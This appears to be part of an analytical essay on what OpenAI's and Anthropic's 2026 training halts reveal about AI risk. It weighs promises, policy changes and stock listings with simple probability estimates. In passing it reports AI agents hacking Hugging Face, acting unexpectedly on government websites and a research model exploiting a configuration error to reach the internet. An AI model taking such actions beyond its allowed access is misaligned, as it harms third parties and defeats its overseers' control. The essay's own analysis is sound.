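Axios called OpenAI's August announcement "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to halt as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's halt should have surprised people who knew both companies' records more than a halt by Anthropic would have.

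Specialists reacted favorably but cautiously. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the halt was a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Freedman believed OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but said the length and strength of that effort would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behavior. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

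Gizmodo was harsher, arguing that the hacks were good publicity because they showed how powerful the models were. It also argued that calls for a slowdown let the companies look like champions of safety without doing much, but it considered even a temporary halt a good place to start.

#### What the halts added to the accidents

The public already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face when it learned of the two-week halt. After an accident like that, a company would probably stop some work whether it feared a catastrophe or only more bad headlines. People therefore learned little about the danger from the halt that they hadn't already learned from the accident.

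The slowdown on August 7 was more informative in this respect. OpenAI said Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack, and it based the slowdown on internal tests the public had not seen. It could have kept the results to itself and avoided the delay.

The September halt came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Reuters also connects the halt to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The timing could have looked like damage control, but a company that had just discovered a fault would also have acted quickly.

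Three days later, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But the Wall Street Journal had reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

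#### What outsiders could see

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure but estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. To the public, the schedule hardly seemed to change. Astra appeared on September 3, about two weeks after the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

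The launch was consistent with a real halt, since Altman had said that a new model would still arrive soon and that the halt would delay later ones. A company can release a model it finished months ago while it suspends work on the next, as the LessWrong post supposes Anthropic did that summer. What a company gives up by halting may therefore appear only as a gap in its release schedule months later, when people have stopped watching for it and many other causes could explain it.

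Companies sometimes halt work without announcing it. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It described the freeze publicly on August 31. A halt that a company hides for four months can hardly have begun as a publicity stunt, but it persuades nobody until the company reveals it, and by then outsiders have only the company's word for it.

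Outside groups have examined some of the incidents. OpenAI worked with METR, an independent evaluator, and Anthropic planned to do the same. An evaluator can confirm that the danger behind a halt was real by reviewing what the agents did. To show how much work a company stopped, the evaluator would also need records of the company's training runs and chip use.

### Halts that a company has promised

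When a company has promised to halt under a stated condition, people who know about the promise learn from a halt mainly that the condition has been met. They learn little about how worried the company is. Similarly, if an airline requires its pilots to turn back whenever a certain light comes on, passengers who know the rule learn that the light came on when their plane turns back, but little about how frightened the pilot is.

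The Astra slowdown followed from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, which required stronger safeguards before work could continue on a model with critical abilities. For hacking, OpenAI defines these partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI had failed to rule out that Astra could do this but had not confirmed it. If OpenAI's tests failed to rule out the ability for every dangerous model and for one harmless model in five, a halt would have a likelihood ratio of 5 and would raise a 10 percent estimate that the model is dangerous to 36 percent. By the September launch, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did cross the threshold.

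A halt that people expect because of a promise can still be stronger evidence than an unexpected one. In the earlier model, with h at 2 percent, suppose candid companies promise to halt and always keep their word, instead of halting half the time. A halt becomes more likely, yet a warning and a halt together raise belief in the danger to 78 percent instead of 64. Carrying on after a warning is also more informative. Belief should then fall back to about 10 percent, where it started, because a candid company would have halted.

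#### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked each level of AI capability to a set of safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the measures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering development and deployment.

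The company dropped this commitment in the version it published on February 24, 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor reported that the old policy had a single trigger, that the new one allows more flexible responses, and that a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast.

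Afterwards, a halt by Anthropic should have been more surprising. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another post by Mowshowitz, reports that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans", and a costly halt would contradict that expectation.

The same people had also lost the trust in the company's word that they would need to believe a halt was real and motivated by safety. Suppose the change led a listener to lower their estimate of the chance that Anthropic is candid from 30 percent to 15, and to raise their estimate of the chance that it is a promoter from 50 percent to 65. With h at 2 percent and no promise in force, a warning and a halt now bring the listener to 43 percent instead of 64. The halt is slightly more surprising than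 before, but it is much weaker evidence.

Some listeners might judge the change more kindly, because a company that no longer intends to keep a promise is more honest if it withdraws the promise than if it leaves it in place until it matters. Anthropic also took the criticism openly. This defense gives reason to think Anthropic is honest about its plans, but not that it is willing to stop, so someone who accepts it should still expect fewer halts.

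The change also affects what people can infer when Anthropic keeps training models. Under the old policy, a listener who trusted the company could take continued training as a sign that its safety measures met its own standards. Under the new policy, the company might continue because its rivals do, so continued training is less reassuring, though it is also easier to reconcile with the company's warnings.

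Anthropic's halt that summer was a weak test of the new expectation. The company disclosed it after most of the work had resumed, and according to the LessWrong post, it was smaller than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also still contained an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so someone who read the whole policy would not have assumed that the company had kept no commitments.

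#### When halts become normal

OpenAI, by contrast, said when it stopped training in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. Altman had already told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that progress on safety would probably set the company's pace "from here on".

People who believe this will find each new halt less surprising. Whether they should also find it less informative depends on how much companies give up by halting. If companies settle into brief halts that don't delay any product, promoters can easily copy them and h rises. Stopping a company's largest training run for six months while competitors continued would still be informative, because a promoter would be unlikely to accept that delay.

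### What a stock-market listing shows

When OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in August and September, neither was publicly traded. Nolan pointed out that both were reportedly preparing to list at trillion-dollar valuations, which gave them reason both to look responsible and to avoid falling behind. Outsiders had no share price to show them which mattered more to investors.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Its first-day price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press, so a 1 percent fall would erase about $17.5 billion. If Anthropic announced a halt and its shares dropped, anyone could see how much investors thought the company had lost, instead of relying on a phrase such as "great cost".

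Founders who own shares would also lose their own money in public. This would make them more like the scholarship applicant Bill Johnston, whose readers trusted him because they could see what he was giving up. Top executives of a listed American company must report most trades in its shares within two business days, so the public could check whether they had sold before the company announced the halt.

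A stock market listing should also make it riskier for a company to give a false reason for halting. If Anthropic presented a failed training run as a safety measure, shareholders who lost money could sue it for misleading them. If this risk cut the share of promoters who would halt from 10 percent to 5, belief in the danger after a warning and a halt would rise from 31 percent to 44. Regular financial reports would help rule out a shortage of cash as the reason for the halt, though they may not show how the company uses its chips from week to week.

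A falling share price can't show why a company halted. Investors would sell if Anthropic gave up a valuable product for safety, but they would also sell if the product had failed. They might also sell because the halt convinced them that AI was dangerous and that strict laws would follow, in which case the fall would reflect that bad news as well as the value of the product the company gave up.

If the company's share price rose after a halt, the public should take the next halt less seriously, because people would have learned that halting raised the company's value. This would be true whether investors welcomed the halt because it made an accident less likely or because it suggested an extraordinarily powerful model.

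A small effect of a halt on Anthropic's share price would be undetectable. Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that the shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing, and according to another Fortune article, they were about 45 percent above it by December 4. In a market that volatile, nobody could confidently attribute a 2 percent fall to a two-week halt. Analysts could compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies on the same day, but a halt might also move the other companies' shares, since investors could learn something about the whole industry from it.

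Shareholders may also make a halt less likely. People expect listed companies to put profit first, and investors who bought shares for growth can sell them or press the company to change course. A long halt by Anthropic would therefore be more surprising than it would have been before the listing, and harder to explain as a gesture that risks little.
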